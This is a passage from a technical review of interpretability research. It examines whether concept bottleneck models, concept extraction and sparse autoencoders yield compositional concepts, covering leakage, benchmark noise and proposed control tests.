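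Concept names can matter just as little. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built bottlenecks from random strings of letters and from Roman law terms. Both reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes. The model used one linear layer to compute the concept scores and another to predict the classes from them, which together are equivalent to a single linear layer.

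Tapli and colleagues then made the concept layer nonlinear by adding a ReLU. Replacing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones now lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, from 85.5% to about 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. The ReLU makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but this experiment doesn't test whether they compose.

### How much do the birds' attributes explain?

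Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the true labels of 112 CUB attributes for each photograph. The best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while a classifier using CCE's 100 concept scores is correct 76.5% of the time.

The first figure isn't a strict upper limit, because only one person labelled each photograph, the labels contain errors, and a yes-or-no label can't show how curved a beak is. CCE can also find concepts that nobody labelled. Still, the gap suggests that CCE's scores contain a lot of information about species that is missing from the standard attributes.

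To see where such extra information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained bottleneck models on the attribute labels and measured how well a linear classifier could predict the species from the resulting scores. Accuracy was 72% when each score could use the whole image. It fell to 43%, close to the accuracy that the attributes themselves allow, when each score could use only a patch 33 pixels wide. Accuracy on the attributes fell much less, from 96% to 90%.

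Even the local scores often responded to the wrong part of the bird. Models trained on labels that were identical for all birds of a species tended to predict the colour of the body, wings or tail from the head, because the head identifies the species. In a concept embedding model, which passes a vector for each concept to the classifier, blurring the relevant body part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random part lowered it by half as much.

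This kind of error is hard to notice in an accuracy figure, but it matters for composition. If the score for "red wing" actually measures whether the bird belongs to a species with red wings, it works on familiar birds and fails on an unfamiliar combination of wing and beak. These models learned from labels, so the result doesn't directly apply to CCE. But CCE's inputs are embeddings of whole photographs, so nothing in the method prevents the same shortcut.

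### Concepts with a nonlinear step

The invariance argument doesn't apply to every kind of concept extraction, so some methods could improve on raw embeddings. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so a linear classifier on its coefficients can draw boundaries that no linear classifier on the embeddings can. Peirone and colleagues also weight concepts nonlinearly, and report that their rebuilt embeddings sometimes outperform the originals.

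*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve classification on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each question, the researchers selected the SAE vectors (up to 128) whose average coefficients differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those coefficients. They compared it with alternatives that included logistic regression and small neural networks trained on the raw internal states of the language model Gemma-2-9B, and tuned every classifier's settings on validation data.

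They then asked what a practitioner would gain by adding SAEs to the available methods. For each question, they picked the method that did best in validation and tested it on new texts. With plenty of balanced data, they picked the SAE for 14 of the 113 questions, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs also didn't improve average performance when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

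The closest thing to a test of composition used eight questions with altered texts, such as texts in a different language or with cartoon characters replacing historical figures. A good concept vector should still work when the context changes, but the SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the raw states. On two of the questions, removing vectors that a language model had judged less relevant improved the results, so the classifiers had partly relied on spurious associations.

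Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a small gain with classical dictionary learning, which solves for each input's sparse coefficients separately. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on eight text datasets.

| Language model | Sparse coding for each input | SAE | Raw internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

Sparse coding leads the raw states by 0.17 points on both models. On Pythia-70M, that lead is about as large as the uncertainty in the raw result (0.16). On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beats the raw states on six of the eight datasets and the SAE on all eight.

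The improvement in classification could come from better concepts or from a larger input, since the classifier receives 2,048 coefficients for each 512-entry Pythia state. Testing a random dictionary of the same size would help separate these explanations.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran a control of this kind on SAEs. They froze the encoder or the dictionary at random values, or allowed the dictionary vectors to move at most 37 degrees from random starting directions. On a benchmark that trains classifiers on a few SAE vectors at a time, these restricted SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Most of the score therefore didn't depend on learning the right vectors.

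A gap of 0.03 can also be close to the noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly evaluated one SAE on that benchmark with different random seeds. Scores from two single runs had to differ by 0.035 to be reliably different when each classifier used one vector, and by 0.012 when it used five. A larger version of the benchmark, built on the 113 questions, was the most reliable measure in the audit, but variants of the same kind of SAE were still hard to tell apart with it.

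### Tests that would isolate composition

The invariance argument suggests a control: rotating the CCE vectors at random within their span, which mixes colour and shape, and retraining the same classifier. If accuracy stays the same, it didn't depend on the individual vectors. The work on model behaviour used the same idea when it compared SAE vectors with rotated mixtures. Testing random vectors from outside the span would show how much the choice of span contributes.

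The control becomes informative if the classifier can use only a few concepts. Recognising red objects takes one score if there is a "red" vector, but usually several after the vectors are rotated. However, limiting the number of concepts also favours conjunction vectors. With nine classes, one for each combination of colour and shape, a classifier needs one conjunction vector per class but two compositional ones. On CUB, one vector per species could therefore do best by this standard, even though such vectors would not explain the classifications.

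Leaving combinations out of training removes that advantage and can expose tilted vectors that ordinary accuracy does not reveal. Suppose four objects are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first entry is colour and the second is shape. If the vectors for "red" and "cube" are exact, a widest-margin classifier for colour trained on everything except the blue cube at (−1, 1) still classifies the blue cube correctly.

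If the "red" vector is tilted towards "cube" by an angle θ, the two vectors still span the plane and the classifier still labels all three training objects correctly. But up to a constant factor, its boundary is now at a "red" score of −sin θ, and the blue cube scores sin θ − cos θ. The classifier therefore labels the blue cube red once the tilt exceeds about 27 degrees. If the training data had included all four objects, accuracy would have been perfect at any tilt below 90 degrees.

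A stricter test would skip the classifier. It would remove all red cubes from the coloured shapes, extract concepts from the remaining images, and use labels to find the vectors that best match "red" and "cube". It would then scale both vectors to length 1, add them, and check whether the red cubes rank first among all the images. There would be no fitted weights to compensate for a bad vector, and the method couldn't have learned a separate vector for red cubes because the images it was given contained none.

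Removing a combination distorts the labelled means that could serve as reference vectors for such a test. Suppose the colours and shapes are exactly additive and orthogonal, equally distinct and equally strong. Without the red cubes, the mean for "red" tilts 18 degrees away from "cube", the mean for "cube" tilts 18 degrees away from "red", and the cosine between them falls from 0 to −0.6. Fitting the vectors for all concepts together by least squares, as Guo and colleagues did with their dialogue sentences, avoids this problem.

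Where labels exist, measures of leakage can add detail. *CBM-Bench* (2026) takes the information a model's score for a concept gives about the class, subtracts the information the true label gives, and divides the difference by the total uncertainty about the class. For example, suppose the classes are the nine combinations and a "red sphere" vector is used for "red". If the vector ranks red spheres first, then other spheres, then other red objects and then the rest, its score gives 1.84 bits of information about the combination, while the label "red" gives only 0.92. Dividing the difference by the total uncertainty of 3.17 bits gives a leakage of 0.29. A vector that tracked only redness would have a leakage of 0.

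*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model, whose accuracy should then fall to chance. CCE has no labels to shuffle, so random vectors are the closest equivalent.

Each of these tests needs more than one dataset. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on CUB but had 92% leakage on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The complete image grids that Uselis and colleagues used to link additivity with accuracy would be a good place to start testing unseen combinations.
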